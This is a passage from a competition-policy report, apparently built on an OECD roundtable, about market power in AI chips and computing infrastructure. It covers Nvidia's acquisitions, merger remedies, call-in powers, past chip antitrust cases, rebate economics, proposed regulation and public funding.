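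In both mergers, a company would have risked a very profitable product to promote a much less profitable one, so relative profitability alone cannot explain the different outcomes. VMware controlled a certification process that competitors needed, while Nvidia had no comparable control over tools already in public use.

The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* argues that Nvidia would integrate Run:ai's software to build another barrier around its chip business. The Commission's findings address this concern well for the tools that existed in 2024, but less well for tools that Nvidia develops later and keeps closed. Because the Commission cleared the deal without conditions, it has no merger commitment to enforce if that happens.

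### What can remedies achieve?

Korea's decision on Synopsys and Ansys shows where a structural remedy works well. Both companies sell software for designing chips and other components, and they competed directly in three markets: tools that estimate a chip's power use early in its design, software for optical design, and software for photonics, which uses light to carry signals. The merged company would have had more than half of each market, and customers were reluctant to switch.

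Korea's authority approved the merger in March 2025 on condition that the companies sell assets in all three markets. The companies proposed the sales themselves under a procedure Korea introduced in 2024, and the authority refined the proposals after consulting competitors and customers. Selling assets suits this kind of overlap because the buyer can replace the competition that the merger removes.

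The authority also considered whether Synopsys might bundle its products or make them work badly with competitors' tools. It dismissed these concerns because the companies' business models were hard to combine, customers usually combine the best tools from several suppliers, and international standards help those tools work together. It cleared other deals without conditions, including AMD's merger with the chip designer Xilinx.

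Nvidia's USD 6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox shows how difficult behavioural remedies can be. Mellanox made the networking equipment that connects processors in data centres. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2019. It reasoned that even if Nvidia used Mellanox's products against competing chipmakers, this would affect only a small part of the GPU market. China's market regulator, SAMR, was more concerned about bundling and approved the deal in April 2020 with conditions. Nvidia had to supply Chinese customers on fair and equal terms, keep its products compatible with competitors' hardware and protect other companies' confidential information.

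SAMR opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and nine months later preliminarily found that it had breached both competition law and the Mellanox conditions. Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*, reported on 3 December 2026 that SAMR had still not published its final conclusions. Nvidia says the findings result from its compliance with US export rules, which allow it to sell Chinese customers only weaker versions of its chips. If so, Nvidia may be unable to satisfy both governments, and the alleged breach would be weak evidence that it tried to shut out competitors.

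The conditions do not expire automatically. Nvidia has been able to ask SAMR to lift them since April 2026, but they remain binding until SAMR agrees. SAMR also kept two of the seven conditions confidential, so competitors and customers, who are often the first to notice a breach, cannot help enforce them. In December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win China's approval. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the confidential conditions.

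For some mergers, neither kind of remedy is attractive. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay USD 40 billion for Arm, whose designs many of Nvidia's competitors use in their own chips. Authorities in the UK, the US and the EU feared that Nvidia would restrict access to Arm's designs or make competing products work less well with them. Selling the problematic business would have defeated the purpose of the deal, because it was the business Nvidia wanted. If Nvidia had promised fair access instead, authorities would have had to supervise much of the chip industry for years. Nvidia and the seller, SoftBank, abandoned the deal in February 2022.

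### Which deals escape review?

Companies usually have to notify authorities of a merger only if it changes who controls a business and exceeds certain thresholds, often based on sales. A minority stake may not give control, and a start-up with valuable technology may have hardly any sales. Perrone suggested that authorities may need a more unified approach that also covers stakes that don't give control. Competition law can still apply to what shareholders do after they invest. Jackson and Hogg warn that the rights attached to a stake can help competitors collude, and mention recent Commission fines on delivery companies for exchanging sensitive information.

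A company can also hire a start-up's key staff and license its technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft did this with Inflection, a developer of AI models. The CMA decided that the arrangement counted as a merger but was unlikely to reduce competition substantially. Germany's authority found that the deal did not meet the national thresholds for review. The European Commission said in September 2024 that it can treat such a deal as a merger under EU rules.

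In autumn 2025 Nvidia reportedly spent USD 900 million to license technology from Enfabrica and hire its chief executive. Enfabrica makes networking chips that it says can connect 100,000 GPUs, so it works in the same field as Mellanox, which Nvidia already owned. Jackson and Hogg include the deal in their chart but do not assess its effect on competition.

When a large company buys a potential competitor, the deal could be a killer acquisition, meant to stop the competitor from becoming a threat. It could also give the competitor's technology the money and customers it needs to succeed. Jackson and Hogg suggest that authorities look at the buyer's internal documents and the price. A very high price may show that the buyer is paying to avoid competition, but it is weak evidence in AI, where companies also pay a lot for skilled engineers.

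The European Commission used to review some small but important mergers under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allowed national authorities to refer deals that fell below the EU thresholds. The Commission accepted these referrals even from countries that could not review the merger themselves. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ended this practice in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* explains that national authorities must now have the power to examine a deal under their own laws before they can refer it to the Commission.

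Some national authorities can call in a deal that falls below the usual thresholds. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai and then referred it to the Commission. Nvidia asked the court to annul the Commission's decision to accept Italy's request, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025). Nvidia argued that Italy had used "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". At a hearing reported in March, judges asked why Nvidia had not contested the call-in before national courts, according to Boyce's *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (2026).

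Nvidia's complaint about uncertainty has some merit. Companies normally want to know which authorities must approve a deal before they sign it, but a call-in power lets an authority step in later. Investors may also be less willing to fund a start-up if they cannot predict whether they will be able to sell it. Jackson and Hogg accept the case for call-in powers but warn against inconsistent or excessive use.

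Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai shows both the drawback and the benefit of calling in deals. Nvidia's interest in the company became known in March 2024, but the Commission cleared the purchase only in late December, after finding no problem. Without Italy's request, however, the Commission would not have examined an acquisition by a company that it considered likely to be dominant. Published criteria and a short deadline for calling in deals would reduce the uncertainty while still allowing authorities to review such acquisitions.

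## What can authorities do beyond merger control?

Merger review applies only when companies make a deal. If a company abuses its market power or fixes prices with its competitors, an authority has to bring a conduct case. In November 2025 Jackson and Hogg found that no authority had yet completed one directly about AI infrastructure, although several were investigating. Authorities can also study a market and advise governments, which can regulate suppliers or pay for alternatives.

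### Which investigations are under way?

In September 2023 France's competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices as part of an inquiry into cloud computing. The inquiry later became a separate case about Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported in July that Umberto Berkani, the authority's head of investigations, said the case was nearly finished but gave no date for a ruling. The authority has not published any accusations against Nvidia. Its 2024 opinion on generative AI listed price fixing, supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination as risks in a market where Nvidia is prominent.

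The US Department of Justice reportedly opened an inquiry after Nvidia's competitors complained. According to the press reports that Jackson and Hogg cite, investigators were asking whether Nvidia gives better prices and earlier deliveries to customers who buy its complete systems. If it does, a cloud company that wants Nvidia's GPUs but another supplier's networking equipment could pay more or wait longer.

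US interest in Nvidia seems to have continued. In September 2026, *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (LeMagIT, 2026) reported that US justice authorities were asking whether Nvidia's hiring of executives from Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, was a disguised takeover. Two weeks earlier, *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (LeMagIT, 2026) had reported that Nvidia might face a lawsuit over the financing it arranges to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips.

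In 2024 the European Commission made surprise inspections of companies that build data centres, because it suspected a cartel or other illegal agreements. The EU's written contribution also mentions preliminary investigations into cloud computing and specialised AI chips, including GPUs and TPUs. According to France's contribution, in November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into the cloud market under the Digital Markets Act. The Act imposes obligations on large digital companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", without the Commission having to prove an abuse first.

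### What can authorities learn from earlier chip cases?

The Commission presented three older cases to the roundtable as precedents. The best known concerns Intel, which dominated the market for central processors when AMD was a much smaller rival. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel EUR 1.06 billion for giving computer manufacturers rebates on condition that they bought all or almost all of their processors from Intel, and for paying manufacturers to cancel or delay products with competitors' processors.

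The EU's General Court annulled the findings about rebates in January 2022. It upheld the findings about the payments, but cancelled the whole fine because it could not work out how much of it related to the payments. The Commission imposed a new fine for the payments alone in September 2023. Jackson and Hogg date the annulment to 2024, the year the EU's highest court rejected the Commission's appeal.

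Paying a customer to delay a competitor's product has no obvious benefit for buyers, but a rebate lowers the price, so an authority has to show that the rebate also excludes competitors. In the Intel case, the Commission lost on this question after some 15 years, including the appeals.

The European Commission's case against Broadcom moved faster. Broadcom had agreements with six makers of television set-top boxes and modems that encouraged them to buy all or most of their chips from Broadcom. In October 2019 the Commission ordered interim measures, which make a company stop a practice while the investigation continues. It can do this when there is a strong initial case and waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm.

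A year later Broadcom made binding commitments. In Europe it promised not to use price or other advantages to get customers to buy any minimum share of their chips from it. Elsewhere it promised only that it would not push customers to buy more than 50% of their chips from it.

The third case concerned predatory pricing. The Commission fined Qualcomm in July 2019 for selling 3G chips below cost to Huawei and ZTE in order to drive out a smaller chipmaker, Icera. The General Court upheld the decision in September 2024.

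This precedent could matter for the free credits that cloud companies give AI start-ups, but their cost would be difficult to measure. An hour on an idle GPU costs the cloud company little more than electricity. During a shortage, the company also loses what another customer would have paid for that hour.

Cases about bundling have had mixed results. In the 1970s IBM was accused of tying memory to its processors, but a court sided with IBM because the court considered the integrated product technically better. The European Commission later fined Microsoft EUR 497 million for bundling its media player with Windows. Nvidia could use IBM's argument to defend selling complete systems, since training speed depends partly on the connections between chips.

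Companies can also break the law by colluding. Makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, fixed prices between 1998 and 2002. In the US, Samsung paid a fine of USD 300 million, Hynix USD 185 million and Infineon USD 160 million, and some Samsung executives went to prison. In 2010 the Commission fined nine companies a total of EUR 331 million. Micron avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

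Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (the successor to Hynix) are now the only makers of high-bandwidth memory. Their history is not evidence that they are colluding today. Jackson and Hogg think collusion is less likely while a technology is changing fast, but they expect the risk to grow as products become standardised and a few companies compete mainly on price. They also warn about bid rigging in data-centre construction, where few companies can do the work and customers are in a hurry.

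### How can a rebate shut out a rival?

A rebate can exclude a competitor even when the market leader still makes a profit. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company needs 100 chips but has to buy 70 from the market leader because its customers' software runs only on the leader's chips. A rival can compete only for the other 30, which economists call the contestable share.

The leader charges USD 100 per chip but takes 10% off every chip if the cloud company buys all 100 from it, for a total of USD 9,000. If the cloud company buys only 70, it loses the rebate and pays the leader USD 7,000. The rival therefore has to supply the other 30 chips for less than USD 2,000, or about USD 67 each, which means cutting its price by a third to beat a 10% rebate.

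If *P* is the list price, *r* the rebate and *s* the contestable share, the rival has to charge less than:

P × (1 − r ÷ s)

Suppose both companies can make a chip for USD 70. The leader earns USD 20 per chip after the rebate, but the rival would lose money at USD 67. If the contestable share were 40 chips instead of 30, the rival could charge almost USD 75 and make a profit. The outcome depends on the contestable share, which is hard to estimate in AI because customers are still adapting their software to new chips.

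A condition that allowed the customer to buy a few chips elsewhere, as Intel's did, would have a similar effect. So would a discount for buying several products together. If customers who buy a complete system pay less for its GPUs, a rival that sells only networking equipment has to compensate them for losing that discount.

### What could a market study add?

In a market study, an authority examines a whole sector without having to suspect a particular company. Most authorities can only make recommendations afterwards, but several can also impose remedies without finding that anyone broke the law.

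Jackson and Hogg found studies of the cloud or generative AI in many countries, but none devoted to AI chips or the supply chain for computing power. Chinese Taipei came close because, according to the OECD's summary of the session, its competition authority had commissioned research on the semiconductor industry.

Two studies from 2026 covered other layers. Japan published a follow-up study in April, and the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) is about AI agents. France had also announced a study of how AI companies get access to energy.

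A study of chips could show how Nvidia decides who gets scarce GPUs first and how many supply contracts require exclusivity, which nobody outside the companies knows. An authority that can demand documents could compare orders with delivery dates to check whether companies Nvidia has invested in wait less than others. It could also measure market shares by future orders, as Jackson and Hogg suggest, because last year's sales quickly become outdated.

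Authorities that are not ready for a full study can hire technical specialists and follow the market. They can also publish guidance or send warning letters, which may change a company's behaviour much sooner than a case would. Jackson and Hogg add that contact with developers and start-ups may encourage insiders to report abuses that outsiders would struggle to see. They also warn that companies will ignore advice if authorities never enforce the law.

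### Would new rules work better?

The EU, the UK, Japan and Korea have introduced ex ante rules, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for digital platforms, so they cover some cloud services but hardly any of the physical supply chain. Some researchers want similar rules for AI infrastructure.

**Access on fair terms.** The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman suggest that dominant suppliers, such as chipmakers, should have to serve all customers without favouring any. Telecoms regulators have often imposed such a duty on monopolies by requiring them to supply on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

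Jackson and Hogg doubt that this would work well for AI chips, because the technology changes quickly and "fair" is hard to define when research costs are so high. Suppose a chip costs USD 5,000 to manufacture, and its designer spends USD 2 billion on development and sells a million chips. A price of USD 7,000 covers both costs. But if the company also spent USD 4 billion on two failed designs, it needs USD 11,000 per chip to recover everything. Capping the price at USD 7,000 would discourage risky research, while allowing USD 11,000 would make customers pay for failures and might reward waste.

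Requiring equal treatment would be easier, because a regulator can compare what different customers pay without deciding what a chip ought to cost. But during a shortage, the regulator would also have to define equal treatment. If every customer received the same fraction of its order, customers would order more than they needed. If the supplier served the earliest orders first, companies rich enough to order years ahead would benefit most.

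Common interoperability standards could make it cheaper to change chips or clouds. Bourreau told the session that measures to help customers move or combine services could increase competition without stopping innovation. Most existing proposals concern the cloud. They might, for example, let a customer move its data and programs to another provider without rebuilding them.

A chip standard meant to weaken Nvidia could strengthen it instead. If a government required all accelerators to run programs written for CUDA, developers could switch chips more easily, but they would also have even more reason to write for CUDA. Nvidia would still control CUDA's development, and its competitors would have to copy each change. Jackson and Hogg therefore advise caution about early standards and suggest that authorities could instead ask governments to fund open-source alternatives, which might later become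 the basis of a standard. This is less risky, but it will achieve little unless programmers use the alternatives.

### Is existing law enough?

BIAC argued that the current rules on dominance are flexible enough for AI infrastructure. It said authorities should act only on specific evidence of harm, because acting too early could deter investment, delay new entrants and create legal uncertainty. It added that a company that has spent heavily on developing a chip will normally want to sell it widely to recover the cost.

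The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright give another reason to wait. A company that is strong in one layer benefits when the other layers are cheap and competitive, so it has a reason to challenge the leaders there. Hagiu and Wright think at least seven large companies may compete across several layers of AI. That would be more competition than most digital markets have, although it would not necessarily help small companies.

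The opposite argument is that enforcement comes too late. A generation of Nvidia chips lasts about a year, while the French case had been open for almost three years by July 2026 without a decision. A competitor that loses its customers in the meantime may not survive long enough to benefit from a ruling.

Jackson and Hogg take a test for new rules from a 2025 paper by Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau. Before adopting such rules, authorities may need stronger evidence both that companies are sufficiently likely to block access or distort competition and that ordinary enforcement would be too slow to deal with it.

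The length of the Intel and French cases supports the second point, although interim measures can speed up enforcement when an authority already has a strong case. The evidence for the first point is weaker for chips, since neither Korea's study nor Japan's found clear signs of misconduct. For now, the case for new rules is stronger in the cloud, where market studies have identified specific obstacles, such as exit fees and licences that make software more expensive on competitors' clouds. For chips, a market study and a greater willingness to use interim measures seem a better first step.

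### What can public money do?

Governments can give smaller companies access to computing power directly. France's Jean Zay supercomputer is free for researchers who publish their work. The French authority recommended letting companies use public supercomputers for a fee, with priority for research. Users get only limited time on these machines, so a company can train a model on them but cannot rely on them to serve its customers.

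Portugal gives start-ups and small companies vouchers for time on supercomputers such as Deucalion. According to Portugal's contribution, each initial voucher includes 1,000 GPU hours, to be used within six months. That is enough to run eight GPUs for about five days, which is useful for an experiment but far less than it takes to train a large model, which uses thousands of GPUs.

The EU has announced 19 "AI Factories", supercomputers with up to 25,000 advanced processors each, and wants five "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each, at a total cost of about EUR 20 billion. Portugal warned that unfair selection criteria could distort competition among companies applying for time on public machines. It also wanted governments to stay neutral between technologies when they buy chips, since a public supercomputer full of Nvidia GPUs would reduce dependence on the large clouds but not on Nvidia.

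EU governments also subsidise chip factories. The Commission treats this aid as exceptional because it can seriously distort competition, and it checks three conditions:

- The factory must be the first of its kind in the EU.
- The aid must not exceed the funding gap, the amount that makes the project as profitable as the company's alternative. If a factory would earn EUR 1 billion in Europe and EUR 1.6 billion elsewhere, the limit is EUR 600 million. The company may have to repay some of the aid if profits are unexpectedly high.
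- The project must have wider benefits, such as a more secure supply of chips or more skilled workers.

The EU's written contribution of 12 November 2025 lists eight decisions since 2022, covering up to EUR 12.8 billion of aid for EUR 28.5 billion of investment. Three weeks later, the Commission told the session that it had approved nine measures, covering about EUR 13 billion of aid and EUR 30 billion of investment. One more approval in between could explain the difference, but the summary does not identify one.

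This aid has done little to relieve the shortage of suppliers in AI chips. The largest grant, EUR 5 billion, supports a factory in Dresden that will mainly serve carmakers and other industries. TSMC, already the leading manufacturer of AI chips, part-owns the factory. STMicroelectronics benefits from three of the eight decisions and Infineon from two. Ephos, a small Italian company that makes light-based chips, received only EUR 41.5 million for the project most clearly aimed at data centres. The Commission acknowledged that the EU has no factories for the most advanced AI chips and said it hoped to attract some.

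Large, established companies can often make the most convincing applications for public funding because they have the money and experience to finish a factory. France warned that this funding could entrench them or replace private investment that would have happened anyway. BIAC and the Secretariat recommended competitive neutrality, the principle that governments should not give some competitors an undue advantage.

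Trade policy can also change who competes, as US export controls on Nvidia's chips have done in China. Governments adopt such controls for security reasons, and a competition authority cannot overrule them. It can, however, point out how the controls harm buyers and suggest a less harmful design.

The US delegation focused on making AI infrastructure easier to build. It described the government's AI Action Plan, which would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department were also supporting efforts to produce more electricity for data centres. Their support included allowing some coordination between companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence.

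BIAC's contribution describes electricity as the biggest constraint on AI data centres, so more power and faster permits would help both new data-centre companies and the hyperscalers. They would not give either group a wider choice of chip suppliers. Authorities would also have to ensure that companies cooperating on energy did not coordinate prices or divide up customers.

### How do authorities work together?

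A few companies supply AI infrastructure to most of the world, so one country's decision can affect customers everywhere. If remedies differ between countries, companies face higher costs and some customers get less protection than others. Broadcom, for example, made stricter commitments in Europe than elsewhere. Authorities can reduce these differences by sharing technical knowledge and coordinating reviews, as Korea did with the EU, the UK and the US when it reviewed the merger of Synopsys and Ansys.

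In 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the two US competition agencies issued a joint statement on AI. They identified specialised chips and computing power as possible bottlenecks and supported fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The same year, the G7 countries called for fair access to AI chips and vigorous enforcement. Neither statement created new legal duties.

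The G7 has since returned to the subject. On 4 December 2026, exactly a year after the OECD roundtable, France hosted a Paris summit of G7 competition authorities and government representatives on the key inputs to AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026).
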